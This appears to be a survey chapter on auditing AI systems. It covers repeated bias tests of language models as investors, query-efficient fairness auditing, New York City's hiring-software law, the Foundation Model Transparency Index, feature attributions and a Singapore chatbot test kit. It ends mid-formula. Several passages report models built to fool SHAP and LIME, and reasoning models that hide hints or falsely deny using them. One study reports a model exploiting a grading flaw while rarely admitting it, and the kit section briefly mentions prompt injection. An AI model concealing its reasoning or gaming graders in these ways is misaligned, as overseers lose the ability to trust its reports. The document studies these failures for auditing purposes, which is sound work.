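Even that result may not last, because the provider can change the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one paired test over 13 months to see whether the findings changed. The models acted as a venture capitalist and decided whether to fund a start-up with a language-learning app and how many euros to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a lower-ranked one in the same country. This produced 216 founder profiles, and each model assessed every profile 25 times.

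Four models took the test in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Six took it again five weeks later, with five extra pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. Facchini reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. These are the advantages of an elite university for the original pitch:

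| Provider and model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google, Gemini Flash | 0.42 (version 2.0) | 0.41 (3.7) | 0.61 (3.8) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 (2411) | 0.51 (2512) | 0.57 (2512) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

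Every run favoured elite graduates and women, with effects for women ranging from 0.07 to 0.54. Across all six pitches, the elite advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini used this advantage as a large, stable effect for testing how long an audit result holds, but doesn't call it unfair, since an investor might have good reasons to value a degree from Harvard.

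Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name after a year, and Facchini sent it the same prompts. The elite advantage shrank from €16,950 to €12,966, the advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalty for having studied in China fell by more than half. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain. But each origin had only three names per gender, and no single change was significant once the analysis allowed for differences between names and for multiple tests. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered.

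The evidence is stronger for one effect in Claude Fable 5.1. Its elite advantage nearly doubled in five weeks, from about €37,000 to €71,000, although Facchini's code and settings had stayed the same, and the change survived correction. Two runs are too few to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation, however, and swings this large make any comparison of two dates less certain. GPT-4.1's results barely changed over the same five weeks.

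The successors were biased in the same direction as the earlier models, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. For its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was €9,000. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. Mistral's effect more than doubled in the table, but the gap in euros did not grow. The new model's amounts varied much less, which makes the same gap larger when measured by d.

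Providers also decide how much warning customers get before a model disappears:

| Provider or host | Notice promised for standard models | What happened to the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Large 2411 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
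| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service in November 2026 |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed V3.1 in May 2026 |

These promises appear in documentation that the providers can edit, and none of the public contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 and announced this in a changelog. Yet New York's Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on a bias audit for up to a year.

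### Keeping an audit up to date

Facchini proposes auditing whole families of models, arguing that a bias they share will outlast any one of them. This worked for the elite advantage but would work badly for race, since Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to showing no clear gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while its larger Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap. An employer can use a family audit to decide which biases to look for in the next model, but the audit can't show in advance that the model is unbiased.

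The second proposal, to record which model version produced every answer, would take little effort and is hard to object to. The gap in Facchini's own 2025 records shows why it matters. But a version label may not be enough. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same label in both runs even though its answers changed, and OpenAI says changes to its infrastructure can alter the output of an unchanged model. Providers would also need to identify the settings and safety filters behind each answer.

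Facchini also wants a new audit whenever a provider announces a change, rather than on a fixed date. This is better than waiting a year after a model has been replaced, but an unannounced change would not trigger an audit. An employer would therefore still need routine checks between full audits, kept small to limit their cost, since each of Facchini's runs took 5,400 calls for a single pitch.

### Getting an answer from fewer queries

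In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that cost by choosing each question based on what the auditor still doesn't know. Their method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), needs only black-box access. It measures the difference between two groups' AUCs to check whether a model is less accurate for one group than the other. The auditor needs a large pool of real texts, each with a correct label and a known group.

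The auditor first sends the model a small sample of texts that includes both groups and both kinds of label, and records its scores. The auditor then trains two small language models as stand-ins. Both must closely reproduce the recorded scores, but one is trained to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The gaps in the two stand-ins give an upper and a lower bound on the real model's gap.

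Both stand-ins then score the texts that the auditor hasn't sent yet. If one gives a comment 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the real model's score will rule out at least one of them, whereas scoring a comment they agree on would add little information. BAFA therefore sends the texts with the largest disagreements, while making sure that no group or label dominates. The auditor retrains the stand-ins with the new scores, which brings the bounds closer together, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough, then uses its midpoint as the estimate.

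Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. They counted the queries each method needed before its average error fell below a target:

| | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
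| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, about 41-fold, was on a detector that the researchers had deliberately biased (an AUC gap of about 0.14) and that was similar in design to the stand-ins. The commercial model is more realistic, and the saving there was about fivefold at the strict target and small at the loose one. BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

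The bounds were also much less reliable for the commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini. They contained the true gap only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the hate-speech detector. They usually missed by only about 0.01, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the bias the auditor was looking for. The researchers could see when the error fell below the target because they knew the true gap, but a real auditor would have to rely on the bounds to decide when to stop.

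BAFA needs fewer queries but more computing power, because the auditor has to retrain the stand-ins after every batch. It also measures something different from a paired test. Hartmann and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other measures of fairness, but they haven't shown that it would reduce the number of calls in a test like Facchini's. For now, it looks most useful for repeated checks of a system whose provider charges for every query, if the auditor has reliable labels and occasionally compares the result with a larger random sample.

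## Transparency: disclosure and explanations

A job applicant can't run a paired test on the software that screens her CV, so she depends on what the employer and the developer choose or are obliged to disclose. They can tell her that a system will assess her, document how it was built and where it fails, or explain why it reached its decision. Verma and colleagues would call the last explainability. An auditor has to check each separately, because a company can announce that it uses a scoring tool without knowing what the developer trained it on, and a thoroughly documented model can still produce false explanations of its answers.

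### Telling applicants: New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

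The notice can be a general statement on the employer's careers page that doesn't mention a particular job. It has to explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adds that employers don't have to provide one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere. The law firm DLA Piper therefore overstates applicants' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

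The audit must report impact ratios, calculated as in the pymetrics study, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. This can miss a gap at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose two groups of 500 people each have 250 members above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them come from one group and 30 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

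The rules don't require a test of statistical significance either. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Half of the 32 Black applicants score above the median, compared with 64% of the 28 Hispanic applicants, so the published impact ratio is 0.78. That is below four-fifths, but the gap has a z-score of only 1.1, so chance could easily explain it. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

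According to the department's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 requires no specific action after an audit, even if the result is bad, although an employer must still obey other laws against discrimination. The law therefore relies on publicity, which is supposed to steer applicants away from employers with bad results and employers away from vendors with biased tools.

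### Which tools count, and whose data

The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the department's rules interpret narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

Two employers might buy the same model. One invites everyone who scores above 70, while the other gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight. The law covers only the first employer, even if the second employer's recruiters nearly always agree with the software. Applicants can't see how an employer weighs the score, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

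The results in the pymetrics case suggest that the rules on data are too loose. An auditor may pool records from every employer that uses a tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool, and the department says the contributing employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. Pooling is optional, but it appeals to a vendor that wants one audit for all its clients, and it can hide failures in individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

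If an employer has too few records for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where that data came from. Auditors may not guess missing demographic details, for example by inferring applicants' race from their names. They must report how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The city doesn't approve auditors. An auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, hold a financial interest in either company, or have helped to build or use the tool. However, a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the system, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules but examine quite different things.

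### What 391 employers disclosed

The first large study of the law took place a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

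| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study can't establish whether the 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. These employers may not use such software, or may have decided that their software falls outside the definition. They may also have sent their notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are violating the law. When the researchers contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used hiring software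 elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

The sample was also atypical of the city's labour market. It consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a plausible motive for withholding poor results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a published disparity could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

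Selective publication would explain the good results, but pooling might too, even if nobody hides anything. The published audits can't show which explanation is right, and they are a poor guide to how biased hiring software is in general.

### Auditing the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the city's complaint line to report problems with hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had received very few complaints, but the auditors' calls suggest this was weak evidence that employers were complying.

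The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. The department had rarely consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

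The 17 issues may not involve 17 different companies, and nobody has established that each one broke the law. But the comparison probably understates the overall problem, because the 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The review could not have identified employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. It declined to study why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than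 the promises because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain.

The department has since become more active in general. A November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner with a bigger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. Yet the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no change to the hiring-tool rules, though it includes changes to the same chapter on hidden fees, subscriptions and funeral prices. More inspectors could catch an employer that publishes a defective audit, but they would have less success with one that keeps the weight it gives its software just below the threshold.

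Newer state laws put more emphasis on notice. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut will require employers from October 2027 to tell applicants the tool's name, what personal data it analyses and where the data come from. Applicants there will learn more about the tool than applicants in New York, but less about how it treats different groups, because Connecticut won't require a bias audit. Its courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Illinois has required notice since January 2026 but has postponed the rules on what a notice must contain.

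Governments have similar trouble keeping track of their own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list is welcome but can still be incomplete, and only a search for unlisted tools would show how much is missing.

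### Documenting a model: the Transparency Index

Even a perfect notice gives an applicant little information about how a model was made, and an employer that builds its tool on someone else's language model may not have that information either. The best-known attempt to measure what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, on which other companies build products.

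The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a developer gets one point for each it satisfies. The indicators cover what went into the model, the model itself, and what happens after release. One is whether the developer discloses the wages of the people who prepare its data. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), added indicators on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor that use. It also made several older indicators harder to satisfy, so that a vague statement would no longer earn a point, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

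Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores each developer on one flagship model. Seven companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. A company that takes part can point to documents the researchers might miss, or disclose something new to gain a point, so a company that didn't take part may have a low score partly for that reason.

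| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies in the middle want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. Developers were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

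The 2024 rise is fairly easy to interpret because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, although it covered more companies. The 2025 fall is harder to interpret because the four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) explain only part of it. An average of 40 for 13 companies means a total of about 520 points, and xAI and Midjourney together contributed 28 of them. Even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the other nine companies would have averaged about 55, still below the 2024 average of 58.

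The remaining explanations for the lower average scores are the stricter indicators, the departure of some developers from the 2024 list, and a real decline in openness. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They may well be right, but the averages alone show only that companies disclose much less than the current indicators cover. To measure a decline, the researchers would have to score the same companies against the same indicators in both years. The scores also describe some models that their developers have since replaced, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

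A more basic objection is that a high disclosure score doesn't mean a model is safe. A developer gets the point for disclosing wages whether it pays well or badly. IBM's score doesn't show that its Granite 3.3 model is safer than xAI's Grok 3, and a company could raise its score by 20 points without changing its model. Some secrecy is also reasonable, for example about details that would help an attacker get around a model's safeguards.

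The objection is correct, and the index should not be read as a safety ranking. Disclosure still matters, because outsiders need documentation to find out whether a system is safe. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could trace the bias in the hospital score to its cause because they knew what its developer had trained it to predict.

Developers can also disclose information privately to governments or selected partners. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which follows 13 organisations, finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, while progress on public reporting is uneven. Private disclosure suits details that would be dangerous to publish, but it does not help a hospital choosing between two models or a researcher who wants to check a developer's claims.

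### Explaining one decision: feature attributions

An applicant who receives a notice and reads the model's documentation still doesn't know why the model rejected her. A common way to explain a single decision is feature attribution, which assigns each input, or feature, a share of the model's output.

The most widely used method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount the earnings grow when that member joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's score as the earnings.

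Suppose a hiring model uses only a test result and years of experience. It gives the average applicant a score of 0.40 and one applicant, Ana, 0.80.

| What the model knows about Ana | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Test result only | 0.60 |
| Experience only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the test result comes first, it adds 0.20 (from 0.40 to 0.60). If it comes second, it adds 0.30 (from 0.50 to 0.80). Its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. Experience adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, exactly the difference between Ana and the average applicant. For n features, the general formula for feature i is:

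φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the average score when the model is given only those features. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sum runs over every such set.

The number of sets doubles with each feature, so the 15 inputs in Amsterdam's Smart Check would give 32,768 sets for each applicant. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or takes shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. Smart Check didn't need this, because staff could read each input's contribution directly.

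Most models can't run with a feature missing, so to hide Ana's experience, the software typically fills in other applicants' experience and averages the results. If features are related, this can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them.

A dishonest developer can build a model that misleads explanation software. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when given a real person's data, but detected the artificial people that explanation software creates and did not discriminate against them. The explanations then tended to attribute the models' decisions to harmless features. An auditor who receives attributions from a developer should therefore recalculate them, or at least compare them with the model's decisions about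 real people.

Even accurate attributions can miss discrimination, so they don't replace a comparison between groups. Nationality could never have appeared in an explanation of Smart Check's scores, because it wasn't an input. The attributions would instead have pointed to the inputs correlated with it.

### Testing an explanation by deletion

An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the model's output, and even a convincing explanation may be unfaithful. An auditor can check faithfulness with a deletion test, by removing the features listed as important in the explanation and seeing whether the output changes.

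Suppose a model scores a CV at 0.80 and the explanation lists two phrases as the main reasons. The auditor deletes them, and the score falls to 0.45. The auditor then puts them back, deletes two other phrases of similar length chosen at random, and repeats this random test many times. If the score falls to 0.74 on average, the listed phrases do affect the score, because deleting them lowered it by 0.35 instead of 0.06. If the two falls were about the same, the explanation would be no better than choosing phrases at random.

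*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020) pairs this test with its opposite. It calls the fall in score after deletion "comprehensiveness". To measure "sufficiency", it keeps only the highlighted text and checks whether the model gives nearly the same score. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If a CV mentions a nursing degree twice and the explanation highlights one mention, that mention alone may be enough to keep the score high, but deleting it changes nothing because the other mention remains.

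That kind of repetition can make a faithful explanation look false. Deletion can also wrongly support a false explanation, because a text with words missing is unlike the training data, and the score may fall just because the input is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in a study of image models by removing the parts of every image that an explanation method marked as important, then retraining the model on what was left. Several popular methods were no better than random choice at finding the important parts. But retraining takes a lot of computing, and it tests a new model instead of the one that made the decision.

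SHAP also has an advantage in these tests because it calculates its values by removing features. If the auditor removes them in the same way, the test is partly circular. A better test replaces the feature with a realistic alternative. If the explanation for a rejection is lack of experience, the auditor can add three years of experience to the CV and resubmit it. The paired tests in the last section work the same way, except that the auditor chooses which feature to change instead of taking it from an explanation.

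### Planting a hint

Language models can explain their answers in words, and reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This working may not show how they reached the answer. To test whether it does, researchers give a model a reason to choose a particular answer, then check whether its working mentions that reason when the model has used it.

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher or a model judge then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

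Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 150 questions and mentions the hint on 40 of them, a disclosure rate of 27%. Models sometimes change their answers without any hint, so the hint did not cause all 150 switches. If about 20 would have happened anyway, the fairer rate is 40 out of 130, or 31%.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) popularized an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often and made up other reasons for choosing it. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

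Reasoning models do better but are far from reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

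The percentages depend heavily on which hints are used. With a different set, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 reported a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested 12 reasoning models with published weights and found rates from about 40% to 90%. The models mentioned hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, which is a problem for customers who see only the answer.

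The measured admission rate also depends on how the reasoning is graded. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same reasoning in three ways. The rate was 74% with a keyword search, 83% with a keyword search combined with model judges, and 70% with a single model judge. The models' ranking also changed. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the graders rather than the models.

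Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests are too harsh, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false, and no short text could list everything that influenced a model. When models answered repeatedly, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it does little to help an applicant whose only explanation omits the decisive reason.

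Asking a model directly what influenced its answer doesn't reliably reveal it. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, asked models to report anything unusual in the prompt and told them they were allowed to use hints. Models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. These denials were false, but "lie" may be too strong a word, because a model may not have accurate access to what influenced it.

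Results are better for difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, such as a coded answer. The models nearly always showed the hint in their reasoning, apparently because they couldn't use it without writing the steps down, as they can with a simple hint like a professor's suggestion.

When deciding whether to interview someone, a model can react to a name, a college or an employer's prestige without writing out any steps, and its reasoning can still sound neutral, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. An auditor has good grounds to investigate if the reasoning mentions an applicant's race, but still has to rerun the application with a different name if it doesn't.

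## Testing a chatbot before release: Singapore's test kit

A language model's account of its own reasoning can be false, so anyone deciding whether to release a chatbot has to test how it behaves. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a guide to this testing, about 100 pages long, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency. Its guidelines are voluntary and cover applications built on large language models (LLMs), such as a bank's customer service chatbot.

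The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), by IMDA's non-profit subsidiary AI Verify Foundation, describes an experiment in which outside firms tested 17 real applications. IMDA drew on this experiment for its test kit. According to the foundation's *What’s next?*, the draft kit covered four risks: false information, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial attacks. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, adds biased decisions. A product team can run the tests itself, and an independent team could use them in an audit.

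### Choosing the risks and the pass marks

IMDA's procedure starts with what people will use the application for. Suppose a clinic plans to add a chatbot to its website. The chatbot will answer questions using the clinic's leaflets, look up appointments for logged-in patients, and advise people with symptoms whether to come in the same day, book a routine appointment or look after themselves at home.

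The clinic next asks which of the five risks apply to each use, and how much harm those risks could do. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that only staff use, and concludes that data leakage and adversarial prompts may matter less for that reason. The clinic's chatbot is open to the public and connected to patient records, so all five risks matter.

The clinic then sets a pass mark for each risk before it runs any tests, so that it can't adjust the marks to suit the results. For severe harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a limit of zero failures in the test set. For other risks, the clinic can compare the chatbot with an earlier version, a similar product or the people who do the job now. Its receptionists get about 5% of such questions wrong, so it allows the chatbot the same error rate.

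| Risk | What could go wrong | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Wrong instructions before a blood test | At most 5% of answers wrong |
| Biased decisions | Later appointments for some groups with the same symptoms | No more changes of advice between groups than between repeats of one message |
| Undesirable content | Encouragement of dangerous self-treatment | No failures, and at most 5% of harmless questions refused |
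| Data leakage | Disclosure of another patient's appointment | No failures |
| Adversarial prompts | A user talks the chatbot out of its rules | No dangerous advice or patient data; at most 5% of other attempts succeed |

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sets a default pass mark of 95% safe responses to its prompts. But a single failure on a high-stakes question requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

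IMDA lets organisations revise a pass mark after testing if they document the evidence. This is sensible when the failures turn out to be trivial, but a company under pressure to launch could also use it to pass. Because each organisation chooses its own pass marks, two chatbots that pass may have met very different standards. Singapore has proposed an international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the kit and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

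### Testing the whole application

In output testing, the clinic checks only the chatbot's replies, not how it produces them. It uses a fixed set of questions to test for problems it can foresee. To look for problems nobody has listed, it uses red teaming, in which people or other models probe the chatbot and adjust their prompts based on its replies.

To test accuracy, the clinic writes questions with reference answers. For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims. Suppose a blood test leaflet has five instructions: eat nothing for eight hours, drink only water, take your usual medicines, bring the referral letter and arrive ten minutes early. The chatbot tells a patient to eat nothing for eight hours, drink only water, skip the morning's medicines and bring the letter. Three of its four claims are right, so its precision is 75%. It gave three of the five instructions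 correctly, so its completeness is 60%. Neither figure reflects that the false claim is the one most likely to hurt somebody, so a person has to read the failures.

If there is no reference answer, the clinic can check whether the leaflet supports each claim the chatbot makes. AI Verify Foundation warns that tools that measure this "faithfulness" may define it in either of two ways. If the chatbot says parking is free and the leaflet doesn't mention parking, the claim passes a test for contradictions but fails a test for support. The clinic also asks questions outside the chatbot's subject, such as how to contest a parking fine, and expects it to decline.

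To test for biased decisions, the clinic can send the chatbot pairs of messages that describe the same chest pain, one from a man and one from a woman. IMDA calls this kind of test perturbation testing. The basic measure is how often the advice changes within a pair, but this doesn't show which group gets worse advice. The clinic can also compare error rates between groups, which IMDA calls parity testing, but then doctors have to decide the right advice for every case.

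Tests for undesirable content check what harmful material the chatbot produces and how easily people can prompt it to. Public question sets cover common harms, but IMDA notes that they can miss local laws and slang. The clinic must also test harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill nits in a child's hair, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

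To test for data leaks, the clinic adds an invented patient to its records, with a distinctive phrase in the notes, then tries to get the chatbot to reveal the record. The phrase exists nowhere else, so if it appears in a reply, the clinic knows the chatbot has leaked the record. IMDA also recommends counting replies in which a chatbot tries to help but gives the wrong details, because the next attempt might succeed. Patients must still be able to see their own appointments, so the clinic tests those requests too.

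Adversarial prompts are deliberate attempts to override an application's safeguards. A user may type one directly, or someone may hide instructions in a document or web page that the application will read. The clinic repeats its tests for leaks and dangerous advice using both kinds of attack and records the share of attacks that succeed. IMDA stresses that these tests cover only part of an application's security.

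### Who grades the answers

An exact rule is the cheapest way to grade replies. A short program can check whether a reply contains the planted phrase or whether the chatbot recommended a same-day appointment, and it always gives the same reply the same grade. But it misses paraphrases. A program that checks for "eight hours" would mark "overnight" wrong, even if a doctor would accept it.

Human experts can judge meaning and danger, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. A model judge can grade thousands of free-text answers against written criteria. IMDA warns that it may favour longer answers, change its verdict between runs or misinterpret the same things as the chatbot it is grading. IMDA therefore recommends that experts check a sample of its grades. The clinic uses rules to check for leaks and appointment advice, doctors to check potentially dangerous answers,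 and a model judge to check the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary answers.

Recent evidence on judges is mixed. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared seven judges with votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' replies. They tested whether a limited number of human verdicts gives a more precise result when used to correct a judge or when used alone. Using the human verdicts alone was more precise for all seven judges, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time for correcting it to be worthwhile, even under the most favourable conditions. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

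These comparisons use ordinary users' preferences, so they are weak evidence of how well judges agree with experts. A user may vote for a fluent answer that a doctor would reject. But checking an answer against a leaflet is probably easier than predicting which of two replies somebody will like. The clinic can find out how well the judge agrees with its doctors only by having them grade some of the same answers.

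### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The model judge marks 120 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers (12%) as wrong. The clinic's doctors also checked the judge on 200 other answers, 100 wrong and 100 right. It caught 90 of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of 90%, and accepted 95 of the right ones, a specificity of 95%.

The 12% includes wrong answers that the judge caught and right answers that it wrongly marked down:

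observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

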